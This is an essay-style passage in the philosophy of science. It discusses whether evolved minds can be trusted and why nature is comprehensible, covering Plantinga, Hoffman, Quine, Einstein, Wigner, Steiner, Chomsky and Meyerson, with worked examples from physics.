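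Our intuitions can be wrong even about objects of middling size that move at middling speeds. In 1980 the psychologists Michael McCloskey, Alfonso Caramazza and Bert Green showed university students a diagram of a curved metal tube, seen from above, and asked them to draw the path a ball would take after shooting through it. The ball goes straight on in the direction it was moving when it left the tube, because nothing pushes it sideways any more. About a third of the students drew a curved path for a C-shaped tube, and about half did so for a spiral tube. Many of the students who made such mistakes had studied physics.

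In later interviews, some people said that the tube gives the ball a force or momentum that keeps it curving for a while and then fades. McCloskey compared this to the medieval theory of *impetus*, in which a thrower puts a power of motion into a stone. Friction may explain why people believe that motion fades, but not why they expect the ball to curve, because nobody has seen a ball leave a tube and keep curving by itself.

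Other experiments suggest that our intuitions are better than the drawings. In 1985 Mary Kaiser and colleagues found that people picked the right path more often when they watched moving pictures of a ball leaving the tube than when they saw a diagram. The following year, Kaiser and colleagues asked about water coming out of a curled hose. Some people who had drawn a curved path for the ball correctly predicted that the water would go straight.

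These results make sense if natural selection made our perception of moving objects more accurate than our explanations of their motion. An animal that has to catch or dodge something needs to anticipate its path, but doesn't need a theory of motion. But the people who got the hose problem right had probably watched a lot of flowing water, so learning may explain their success just as well.

### Would false beliefs have served us as well?

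The American philosopher Alvin Plantinga thinks that evolution makes matters much worse for anyone who doesn't believe in God. He accepts that evolution could be true. His target is its combination with *naturalism*, the view that there is no God or anything like God. In books from 1993 onwards he has argued roughly as follows:

1. If naturalism and evolution are both true, the probability that our faculties are reliable is low, or else we can't tell what it is.
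2. Anyone who accepts both and sees this has a reason to doubt that their faculties are reliable.
3. That is a reason to doubt every belief they have, including their belief in naturalism and evolution.
4. So nobody who sees this can rationally believe in both.

The argument for step 1 is that selection rewards behaviour, and very different beliefs can produce the same behaviour. Plantinga imagines a prehistoric man named Paul who has to run away from a tiger. Paul might run because he thinks the tiger is dangerous. But he would also survive if he wanted to pet the tiger and believed that the best way to do so was to run away from it.

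Plantinga also argues that, for a naturalist, a belief affects behaviour through its physical properties in the brain, whatever it is about. The belief may then be as likely to be false as true. If someone has a thousand independent beliefs, each with an even chance of being true, the probability that at least three-quarters are true is less than 1 in 10⁵⁸.

Branden Fitelson and Elliott Sober replied in 1998 that selection can choose only among variants that actually occur. Zebras with machine guns would cope well with lions, but we don't have to explain why zebras run away instead of shooting, because no zebra ever had a gun. Similarly, we can't estimate the chance of evolving reliable minds by counting all the strange combinations of beliefs and desires that would have saved Paul.

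Paul's false belief also helps him only while he has the one desire that compensates for it. If he wants to warn his children about the tiger, or keep it away from his goats, he will need another odd desire to make up for his mistake. True beliefs about where the tiger is and what it does will help him whatever he wants. The calculation with a thousand beliefs has a similar weakness, because beliefs aren't independent. A single pair of eyes produces many of them, and what a brain state is about surely has something to do with what normally causes it.

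Fitelson and Sober also objected to treating reliability as all or nothing. Evolution could have made us reliable about some things and unreliable about others, and experiments like the one with the tube suggest that it did. That gives us reason to doubt particular intuitions, but not to doubt everything we believe.

Their remaining objection was that we may have other evidence. A given lottery ticket is very unlikely to win, but we can believe that it won once we have read the result. Plantinga would answer that we have to use our suspect faculties to collect the other evidence. If you learn that you have taken a drug that makes most people unable to reason, you can't reassure yourself by marking your own test. This is his best point. But you know what the drug does to people, whereas the case for step 1 depends on a doubtful way of estimating probabilities. And if being *unable to tell*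 how likely our faculties are to be reliable were enough to undermine every belief, believers in God would have the same problem, because, as Arnauld told Descartes, they have to trust their faculties to conclude that God made those faculties trustworthy.

### Does fitness beat truth?

The psychologist Donald Hoffman makes a similar claim about perception and supports it with models. In 2010 Justin Mark, Brian Marion and Hoffman simulated creatures competing for territories that held varying amounts of food and water. Some creatures saw the true amounts, while others saw only a few crude categories. In some versions, these categories reflected the resources' value to the creature rather than their quantity. Seeing more detail also took more time and energy. In many of these contests, the creatures that saw the true amounts died out.

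The argument doesn't depend on detailed perception using more resources. Suppose that salt comes in four amounts. The smallest and largest are worth nothing to an animal, and the two in between are worth 10 each. The animal can see only two colours.

| Amount of salt | Worth | Colours by quantity | Colours by worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | blue | blue |
| 2 | 10 | blue | yellow |
| 3 | 10 | yellow | yellow |
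| 4 | 0 | yellow | blue |

An animal whose colours show how much salt there is can tell less from more, but this doesn't help it choose, since the amounts shown by each colour are worth 5 on average. An animal whose colours show how much the salt is worth to it always chooses well, although it can't tell the smallest amount from the largest. Hoffman concludes that perception is like the icons on a computer screen, which let us use files without showing us anything about what files are really like.

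In 2021 Chetan Prakash, Hoffman and colleagues published a theorem to the same effect, called "Fitness Beats Truth". It compares two ways of using the same sensations to choose, for instance, between two pieces of fruit. An organism using the *truth* strategy works out which state of the world most probably caused each sensation, then chooses according to what that state is worth. An organism using the *fitness-only* strategy chooses according to what each sensation has been worth on average.

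Suppose a sharp smell comes from fresh fruit six times in ten and from poisonous fruit the other four, while a faint smell always comes from stale fruit. Fresh fruit is worth 10, stale fruit 3 and poisonous fruit −20. The truth strategy takes the sharp smell to mean fresh fruit and chooses the sharp-smelling fruit, which is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average. The fitness-only strategy chooses the stale fruit and gets 3.

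The theorem covers all possible ways of assigning worth to states of the world, and all initial probabilities for those states. If there are *n* sensations, the probability that the fitness-only strategy does strictly better is at least (n − 3)/(n − 1). This minimum is 50 per cent for 5 sensations, 80 per cent for 11 and 98 per cent for 101.

The mathematics is correct, but the "truth" strategy is an odd way to seek truth because it ignores a 40 per cent chance of poison. An animal that correctly believed the fruit was probably fresh but quite possibly poisonous would leave it alone, just as an animal using the fitness-only strategy would. So the theorem shows that it is dangerous to treat the most likely possibility as certain, not that accurate beliefs are a disadvantage.

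The probability in the theorem also depends on counting every assignment of worth, erratic or smooth. In most assignments, the worth of a pool of water would have no orderly connection with how much water it holds. Wolpert's theorem about rules of prediction raised the same problem.

Manolo Martínez argued in 2019 that Hoffman's conclusion holds only for creatures that rely on a single cue. The value of a lump of salt to an animal depends on how much salt is in the lump and how much is already in the animal's body. If the animal gets information about these two amounts separately, it has to combine that information, and to do so well it needs to represent the amount of salt in the lump independently of its current value to the animal.

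We use the same perceptions for many purposes. We might look at a stick to see whether it would burn or whether it would make a weapon, and it looks the same either way. In a simulation by Marlene Berke and colleagues (2022), as the number of unrelated goals increased, the most successful perceptual systems became harder to distinguish from truthful ones. The salt example shows why. Suppose that after heavy sweating the animal needs the largest amount. Colours by worth are no longer enough, because the largest and smallest amounts are both blue. The animal now needs at least three colours, and a third goal might require all four.

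These replies also explain why Paul's mistake about the tiger would have harmed him so much. A representation can be quite false and still serve one purpose, but it can hardly serve many different purposes without getting right whatever they have in common. Selection should therefore favour representations that match the structure of features such as distance, amount and solidity, which matter for nearly everything an animal does. It gives us much less reason to trust responses that serve a single purpose. Rotten meat, for example, disgusts us because eating it used to kill people, but it does not disgust vultures.

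### What selection left to us

If this is right, evolution can explain why we expect unsupported things to fall and fire to burn, and why we can tell one animal from another. It can't directly explain how we know the charge of an electron. But we can use the abilities it gave us for purposes they didn't evolve to serve, and we have found ways to make up for many of their defects.

The simplest way to check a human sense is to use an instrument. Lukewarm water feels warmer to a cold hand than to a hot one, but a thermometer gives the same reading either way. A thermometer can be wrong too, so we compare it with others that work differently. Mathematics lets us reach conclusions that intuition can't. A student can follow the calculation of how far starlight should bend near the Sun, even though nobody has a feeling for the answer.

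We can also correct one another. In a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to pick the cards you must turn over to check that every card with a vowel has an even number on its back. Most people choose the E, often together with the 4. The answer is the E and the 7, because a vowel on the back of the 7 would break the rule, while nothing on the back of the 4 could. David Moshman and Molly Geil reported in 1998 that about one in ten students solved the puzzle alone, but about three-quarters of small groups did. One person could show the others why the 7 mattered, and the others could recognise a good reason. Discussion doesn't always help so much, and a group can share a mistake.

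### Using science to vouch for the mind

We learned about evolution by using our minds to study fossils, genes and statistics. So it looks circular to use the theory of evolution to show that our minds are reliable.

Quine (1969), in *Epistemology Naturalized*, agreed that this would be circular if we were trying to prove science from foundations outside it. But he thought philosophers had to give up that project anyway, since even a modest generalisation covers more cases than anyone has observed. "The Humean predicament is the human predicament", he wrote. If we only want to understand how we get from observations to theories, he argued, we may use whatever we know, including psychology and biology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard van Orman Quine* notes that he would accept any circularity in this. He liked to compare science to a boat that we have to rebuild while staying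 afloat in it, an image from the philosopher Otto Neurath.

This answer won't persuade anyone who doubts that our knowledge is reliable at all. The inquiry is still useful, because it can show that some of our intuitions are wrong. Psychologists who studied how people think about moving balls found mistakes, which give us a reason to distrust our intuitions about that motion. Descartes's circular argument was less useful because he had no comparable way to find out that some of his clear perceptions were false.

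Hoffman relies on the same sort of reasoning, but he takes it too far. He holds that space, time and physical objects are only icons. Brains, DNA and the fossils from which we learned that perception evolved would then be icons too. He answers that he needs only the abstract mathematics of selection, which applies to anything that varies and reproduces. But we would still need a reason to think that it applies to us, and all our evidence for that concerns physical things. Scientists can use a belief to discover that it is inaccurate, as when they used Newton's theory to find the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, but they couldn't have done so if the discrepancy had shown that there were no planets.

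Quine's answer also affects what we can mean by a match. Hubálek (2025), in *On Two Underappreciated Motifs of Quine's Naturalism*, reads Quine as closer to anti-realism than to realism, because he thought we can say what exists only from within some theory. On this reading, a zoologist who finds that a bird's sense of similarity correctly separates the poisonous butterflies in its wood from the harmless ones is comparing the bird's kinds with those of zoology, not with kinds that nobody has conceived. Hubálek also quotes a note in which Quine wrote that we project similarity onto the world from our own associations.

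Even if we project similarity onto the world, the similarities we project can fail to fit it. A bird may treat a poisonous butterfly as similar to an edible one, but it will still be sick if it eats the poisonous one. Quine wrote that "Man proposes; the world disposes", though he thought the world's only part was to make our predictions come out true or false.

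## How much of nature can we understand?

A remarkable number of our predictions come true. Einstein (1936), in *Physics & reality*, called the world's comprehensibility its "eternal mystery" and thought we would never explain it.

Einstein used "comprehensible" in what he called its most modest sense, meaning that we can put our sense impressions into some sort of order. We do this by making up general concepts and relating them to one another and to the impressions. The concept of a bodily object comes first. If we get the same cool, smooth impressions whenever we reach into a cupboard, we start to think of a bottle that stays there when the door is shut. Einstein denied that we extract such concepts from experience. He compared a concept to the number on a cloakroom ticket, which is nothing like the overcoat but lets you get it back.

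Einstein (1952), in *On the Rational Order of the World*, a letter to his friend Maurice Solovine, argued that science finds order in the world itself, even though we invent the concepts. If the order were only ours, it would be like the alphabetical order of words, which we can impose on any language. People proposed the axioms of Newton's theory of gravitation, but the theory could succeed only if the world was highly ordered.

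Einstein also told Solovine that a priori we should expect chaos. This claim is harder to defend, because we have no good reason to give every possible sequence of observations equal weight. Still, nature might not have been orderly, and we can ask why it is.

### The frog's physics

Hartle thinks the universe's comprehensibility would be a mystery only if we observed the universe from outside. We are inside it, among the creatures that can exist only where there are regularities to exploit. *Why Our Universe Is Comprehensible* gives the example of a frog catching a fly. The frog relies on a crude version of Newton's laws of motion. It also relies on facts about flies that are due to accidents of evolution, such as that they gather near ponds.

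Hartle expects creatures that make predictions to exist only between the universe's early and late stages, when it is regular enough to predict and varied enough to make predicting worthwhile. The early universe was a hot plasma, the same everywhere to about one part in 100,000, so a creature would have gained little by telling one place from another. In the distant future the universe will be cold and nearly empty.

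This argument still guarantees only as much order as such creatures need, which may be very little. Hartle counts even bacteria and thermostats as users of regularities, and a universe regular enough for a thermostat to work might be almost wholly incomprehensible to a physicist. The argument also covers only past regularities, so it can't answer Hume's question of what justifies us in expecting them to continue.

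Walker (2016), in *The Descent of Math*, similarly notes that we could exist without mathematical physics, whereas if a constant that governs the strength of electric forces differed by four per cent, stars couldn't make carbon and we wouldn't exist. To explain why we have mathematical physics anyway, Walker conjectures that the universe tends towards states from which many others can be reached. Knowledge makes more states reachable. The Moon got into orbit without anybody knowing the law of gravitation, but the International Space Station could not have. If this is right, minds that understand physics would be likely to arise. But showing that knowledge opens up possibilities doesn't show that the universe tends to produce whatever opens them up.

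### What physicists won't consider

The philosopher Nicholas Maxwell argues that physics already assumes nature is comprehensible to a considerable degree. One could propose that Newton's law of gravitation holds until 2050, after which the force weakens with the cube of the distance, or that the law holds for everything except pairs of gold spheres weighing more than a thousand tons each. These theories fit our observations as well as Newton's does. They would fit even better with a special clause for each case that Newton's theory gets wrong, such as Mercury's orbit, but no physicist would take the result seriously. Maxwell concludes that physics assumes, whatever the evidence, that all such patchwork theories are false.

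He wants scientists to state their assumptions openly. He sorts these into a hierarchy of seven levels so that scientists can revise the riskier ones without giving up the rest.

| Level | What science accepts |
|---|---|
| 7 | We can gain some knowledge of our local circumstances |
| 6 | We can discover something about the universe that helps us improve our methods |
| 5 | The universe is comprehensible in some way, perhaps through a god's purposes |
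| 4 | It is physically comprehensible, so that some unified theory of everything is true |
| 3 | Everything is made of one sort of thing, such as particles, fields or strings |
| 2 | Our present fundamental theories |
| 1 | The results of observation and experiment |

Maxwell would keep level 7 permanently, because if it is false, we can't learn anything, no matter what we assume. Physicists have changed their minds about level 3 several times, and he expects them to do so again.

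Someone who only wants to *find* a good theory can try the unified ones first without believing that the others are false. But a space agency that plans a mission for 2051 relies on the force not changing in 2050. So Maxwell is right that we make such assumptions whenever we use a theory.

Level 4 is a much stronger assumption. The agency assumes that one particular patchwork is false, which doesn't require a single theory to cover everything. As Maxwell says, our two best theories, general relativity and the standard model of particle physics, don't fit together. He accepts level 4 because the search for unity has been so fruitful. That is an excellent reason to keep searching, but even if the two theories never fit together, each could still work where it works now.

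### Wigner and the helium atom

Peirce suspected that there was "some secret" in how well our ideas apply to nature, and the physicist Eugene Wigner used the remark as the epigraph to a 1959 lecture on mathematics. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Mathematics in the Natural Sciences* (Wigner, 1960) argues that mathematicians develop their more advanced concepts because these lend themselves to ingenious and beautiful arguments. The concepts also describe atoms extremely well, which nobody would expect of ideas developed for that reason, and Wigner called this a gift that "we neither understand nor deserve".

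In the 1920s Werner Heisenberg devised rules for calculating the behaviour of atoms. Max Born noticed that they were the rules for multiplying *matrices*, square arrays of numbers that mathematicians had studied long before. Born, Heisenberg and Pascual Jordan then replaced position and momentum in the equations of classical mechanics with matrices. Wolfgang Pauli applied the new theory to hydrogen and got the right answer. Wigner didn't find this miraculous, because Heisenberg's rules had drawn on an older theory of hydrogen.

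Heisenberg's original rules made sense only for atoms whose electrons would move in a certain repeating way under classical mechanics, and helium's two electrons would not. Physicists applied the matrix theory (or an equivalent one) to helium anyway. By the time Wigner was writing, their calculation of helium's lowest energy agreed with experiment to one part in ten million.

Newton's law had done something similar. According to Wigner, Newton could check it only to about four per cent, but it proved accurate to better than a ten-thousandth of one per cent. So the law was at least forty thousand times as accurate as his evidence for it.

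Wigner stressed that such laws cover very little of what we know. Two rocks dropped together from the same height land together whether or not it is raining, and whoever drops them. If everything made a difference to everything else, we could never have discovered this. But the law doesn't explain why there are rocks, or an Earth for them to fall to. Physicists set such facts aside as *initial conditions* and look for simple laws in what remains. The match between nature and physicists' capacity to understand it therefore depends partly on which facts they have agreed not to explain.

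### Three replies to Wigner

One reply is that mathematics suits physics because much of it came from physics. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Applicability of Mathematics in Physics* gives the example of calculus, which people learn by looking at accelerating bodies. The reply works well for calculus, but it is a poor explanation of why complex numbers, which involve the square root of −1, suit physics. Algebraists introduced them in the sixteenth century to solve cubic equations, and they are now central to quantum mechanics.

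The mathematician Richard Hamming pointed out in 1980 that we select the mathematics we use, and try something else when it doesn't work. Maddy (2008), in *How Applied Mathematics Became Pure*, compares mathematics to a well-stocked warehouse from which scientists choose what they need. Some mathematics goes unused for a long time. Around 1850 Arthur Cayley defined an abstract *group*, a structure now used to study symmetry. Hardly anyone took notice until the 1870s, when there were enough examples to make the idea useful, and it didn't enter physics until the 1920s. When scientists have so much mathematics to choose from, it isn't surprising that some of it fits nature.

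The remaining reply is that we forget the failures. Mathematics has been much less successful in biology and economics than in physics. Even in physics, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, there is no general formula for how three bodies move under one another's gravity. (This failure is less serious than it sounds. Computers can work out the motions step by step, which is how astronomers predict eclipses.)

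Selection explains why physicists had a theory that fit hydrogen, but not why the same theory fit helium, since nobody had used helium to choose it. The obvious explanation is that both atoms obey the same laws. But then we should be surprised that a few laws hold so widely and that we can find them. This is Einstein's mystery again, and the beauty of matrices adds little to it.

### Discovery by algebra

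The philosopher Mark Steiner thought that Wigner had missed the real puzzle, because a concept might describe nature well and just happen to be mathematical. In *Connections between mathematics, physics and FOM*, Steiner (2000) asks instead how physicists *discovered* their laws. He says they guessed that the unknown laws would be mathematically similar to ones they already had, even when they knew the old ones were false. But what counts as mathematics depends on mathematicians' tastes. Chess can be defined as exactly as any other structure, but Steiner never met a mathematician in the core of the subject who considered it mathematics. He adds that some of the guesses depended only on notation.

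His example is Paul Dirac's equation for the electron. In units where the speed of light is 1, relativity relates a particle's energy *E* to its momentum *p* and mass *m*:

E² = p² + m²

Dirac wanted an equation for *E* itself. Taking motion in one direction only, we can try

E = αp + βm

and look for values of α and β that make it work. Squaring both sides, and being careful about the order of α and β, gives

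E² = α²p² + (αβ + βα)pm + β²m²

This agrees with the first equation if α² = 1, β² = 1 and αβ + βα = 0. Ordinary numbers can't meet all three conditions, because each would have to be 1 or −1, making αβ + βα either 2 or −2. But the order in which we multiply matrices can affect the result, and some matrices do meet all three. For motion in three dimensions, Dirac needed four-by-four matrices. He introduced the extra rows to make the algebra work, and they turned out to account for the electron's spin and for antimatter, which Carl Anderson found in 1932.

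Dirac had physical reasons for wanting the kind of equation that led him to antimatter, even though his method looks like a trick with symbols. The equation had to be consistent with relativity, and it had to use *E* rather than *E*² because in quantum mechanics the present state should determine the next one. The trick helped him find an equation that met these requirements.

We also need to know how often such guesses fail. In 1867 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed that atoms were knotted rings in the ether. The idea was elegant and inspired the first tables of knots, but it was wrong about atoms. Steiner reports that sceptics object to Wigner that most attempts to apply a given mathematical concept fail. This objection seems at least as strong against Steiner himself, since we can't judge a strategy for guessing by its successes alone.

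Steiner's best reply is probably the discovery of quarks. Physicists had used a group called SU(2) to treat the proton and the neutron as two states of one particle. They guessed that a similar group, SU(3), would sort a larger family of particles, and this guess led them to quarks. Steiner is right that quarks can't explain why the guess was rational, because nobody knew about them yet, but they can explain why it succeeded. Peirce drew the same distinction between the cause of good guessing and the reason for trusting it. Physicists had reason to trust this guess because SU(2) had worked, just as Priestley had reason to try the inverse-square law on electricity.

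If so, the laws of nature only have to resemble one another in ways that our mathematics picks out, and the universe needn't favour human taste. That is still a nontrivial match between nature and our mathematics. Steiner calls the physicists' strategy anthropocentric, meaning that it gives humans a special place in the universe. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes this to mean that God made the universe for us, but Steiner's 2000 summary of his argument doesn't mention God.

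### Gravity without a cause

So far "understanding" has meant finding laws that work. In the seventeenth century many people wanted more. When Galileo described how bodies fall without explaining why, Descartes complained that Galileo should first have found out what weight is. On this view, explaining something meant showing how bits of matter pushed one another, as the parts of a clock do.

Newton's theory didn't meet this standard. It implied that the Sun pulls on the Earth across millions of miles, but gave no mechanism for the pull. Christiaan Huygens wrote to Leibniz that the principle of attraction "seems to me absurd". Leibniz agreed, and said that a planet held in orbit this way would need a perpetual miracle. Newton himself, in a letter, called it a great absurdity that one body should act on another through a vacuum "without the mediation of anything else". In the *Principia* he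 wrote that he had not found the cause of gravity and would not invent one. He said it was enough that gravity existed and followed the laws he had given.

Newton's law of gravity was enough to make predictions, even without an explanation of how gravity works. In 1758 Alexis Clairaut and two colleagues calculated how long Jupiter and Saturn would delay Halley's comet, though they knew no more than Newton about how Jupiter pulls on a comet. They expected the comet to pass closest to the Sun in April 1759, give or take a month, and it did so in March.

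Maxwell concludes that Huygens had the wrong standard of intelligibility. A hard particle that acts only by contact is the same as one surrounded by a force that is infinite at its surface and zero everywhere else. That need not be the only intelligible kind of force. In 1758 Roger Boscovich proposed point particles whose forces change smoothly with distance, and by that standard Newton's theory is highly intelligible.

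Hume's argument about billiard balls supports Maxwell here. If Hume was right, we were only used to pushing and never understood it in the way Huygens wanted to understand gravity. Physicists now explain the push by electrical forces and quantum effects among the balls' outer electrons.

Huygens's demand for an intelligible cause was a bad reason to reject Newton's theory, but it did point to a feature that physicists later had to give up, which was instant action at a distance. In Einstein's theory, a change in the Sun's gravity takes about eight minutes to reach us, as its light does.

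### Problems and mysteries

The linguist Noam Chomsky takes a gloomier view. In "The Mysteries of Nature: How Deeply Hidden?" (2009), he argues that after Newton, scientists gave up hope of showing that the world itself was intelligible and settled for intelligible theories of it. We can follow Newton's mathematics and still have no idea how one body could attract another.

Chomsky attributes this to our biology. A rat can learn many mazes, but not one in which it has to turn right at every prime-numbered junction, because it has no concept of a prime. Our ability to form scientific theories also evolved, and he thinks any such ability must have limits. He calls questions within those limits *problems*, which we may hope to solve, and questions beyond them *mysteries*, though a creature built differently might find them easy.

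Colin McGinn applied this idea to consciousness in an article of 1989. He thinks that there is a perfectly natural explanation of how brains produce conscious experience but that we can't grasp it:

1. Some property of the brain explains consciousness.
2. We could form a concept of this property only by introspection, by observing brains, or by working out what would explain our observations of brains.
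3. Introspection acquaints us with experiences, but not with the brain.
4. Observation acquaints us with the brain, but not with experiences.
5. To explain what we observe in brains, we need only more properties of the same physical sort.
6. So we can't form the concept.

Step 2 depends on a view of concepts that Einstein rejected. If scientific concepts are free creations, like the cloakroom number, we don't have to derive them from what we observe or feel. Nobody arrived at the idea of curved space-time by observing something curved and something spatial and combining the two. McGinn could reply that physicists stretched familiar geometrical ideas by analogy, and that we have no such starting point for consciousness. But that is a claim about which ideas people will have, and it is hard to see how anyone could establish it in advance.

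Daniel Dennett objected that the comparison with animals is misleading. A monkey can't answer questions about electrons, but it can't understand the questions either, whereas we do understand the questions that are supposed to be beyond us. This is somewhat encouraging, but it doesn't prove that we can understand the answers, since a child can understand the question of why a chess player resigned and never be able to follow the answer.

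Chomsky is surely right that we have *some* limits, but it is much harder to say where they are, because a mystery and a difficult problem look alike until somebody solves the problem. In 1835 Auguste Comte declared that we would never learn what the stars are made of. Within thirty years, chemists and astronomers were finding out from the stars' light. His mistake shows how easily one can take the limits of current methods for permanent ones. It doesn't refute Chomsky and McGinn, because Comte was wrong about what information we could get, while they are talking about ideas we can't form.

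### Agreement about the numbers

Quantum mechanics fits Chomsky's description better than gravity does. Physicists agree about how to calculate the energy of a helium atom, but disagree about what the atom is like. The theory describes the atom's two electrons with a single wave, which has a value for every pair of places where the electrons might be. Each place takes three numbers to specify, so the wave is defined over six dimensions and can't be a ripple in ordinary space. In Bohm's theory, the wave guides the electrons along definite paths. Followers of Hugh Everett think that there is only the wave, and that every possible result of a measurement occurs in some branch of it. Others treat the wave as a device for predicting what we will observe.

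Hartle's version of the theory allows several descriptions of the same universe that we can't combine into one, and doesn't favour any of them. He therefore thinks we can understand the universe in different ways and at different levels of detail.

Physicists need to understand the theories they use. Dirac reportedly said that he understood an equation if he could tell what its solutions would be like without solving it. Somebody who can't do this will struggle to know what to calculate or whether an answer is reasonable. So science needs theories that are within our mental capacity to use, but it can make a lot of progress without agreement on what those theories describe.

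### What stays the same

Émile Meyerson, a chemist who became a philosopher, thought that scientists had never really given up wanting to understand. In *Identity and Reality* (1908) he distinguished between finding a law, which lets us predict a change, and explaining the change, which he thought we do by finding something that stays the same throughout it. When two grams of hydrogen burn in sixteen grams of oxygen, we get eighteen grams of water. The gases seem to have vanished, but when we learn that the same atoms are there in a new arrangement, we feel that we understand.

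Meyerson thought this desire for identity was so strong that scientists accept conservation laws on rather little evidence. In 1843 James Joule measured how much work it takes to produce a given amount of heat. If energy is conserved, the amount of work should always be the same, but some of his results were more than 50% larger than others. Joule was convinced anyway, and later measurements proved him right.

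But we can't work out by reason alone *what* stays the same. When hydrogen turns into helium in the Sun, about 0.7 per cent of the mass is lost as energy escapes, so physicists had to stop treating mass as conserved on its own. In 1918 the mathematician Emmy Noether showed that a system's energy stays constant if the laws that govern it don't change with time. We have to find out whether those laws change.

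Meyerson also thought that complete success would be self-defeating, because showing that everything stays the same would explain change by denying that there was any. But not everything stays the same. If you pour a litre of water at 80°C into a litre at 20°C, you get two litres at about 50°C. The total energy hardly changes, so by that measure nothing has happened, yet the water never separates again into hot and cold. Meyerson took such one-way processes as proof that nature is only partly intelligible.

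That may be too strict about what counts as understanding. In the nineteenth century Ludwig Boltzmann explained such processes by counting arrangements. Suppose a box contains four fast molecules and four slow ones, with four molecules in each half. There are 70 ways to choose which four are on the left. Only one of these has all the fast molecules on the left, but 36 have two of each kind in each half. With a hundred fast and a hundred slow molecules, fewer than one arrangement in 10⁵⁸ has all the fast ones on the left. So if the molecules keep moving about, we should expect hot and cold to mix rather than separate. This explains a real change without showing that things had actually stayed the same.

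The explanation has a gap, however, because the laws of motion that Boltzmann used work equally well backwards. If we only counted arrangements, we would conclude that the water was probably mixed in the past too, when in fact somebody had just poured it from a kettle. To explain why there was hot water to pour, we have to go back to the fuel that heated it, then to the Sun, and eventually to the beginning of the universe. Hartle traces the one-way character of such processes to the universe's early state, which was far more orderly than most of the states it could have been in. There is no agreed explanation of why it began that way.
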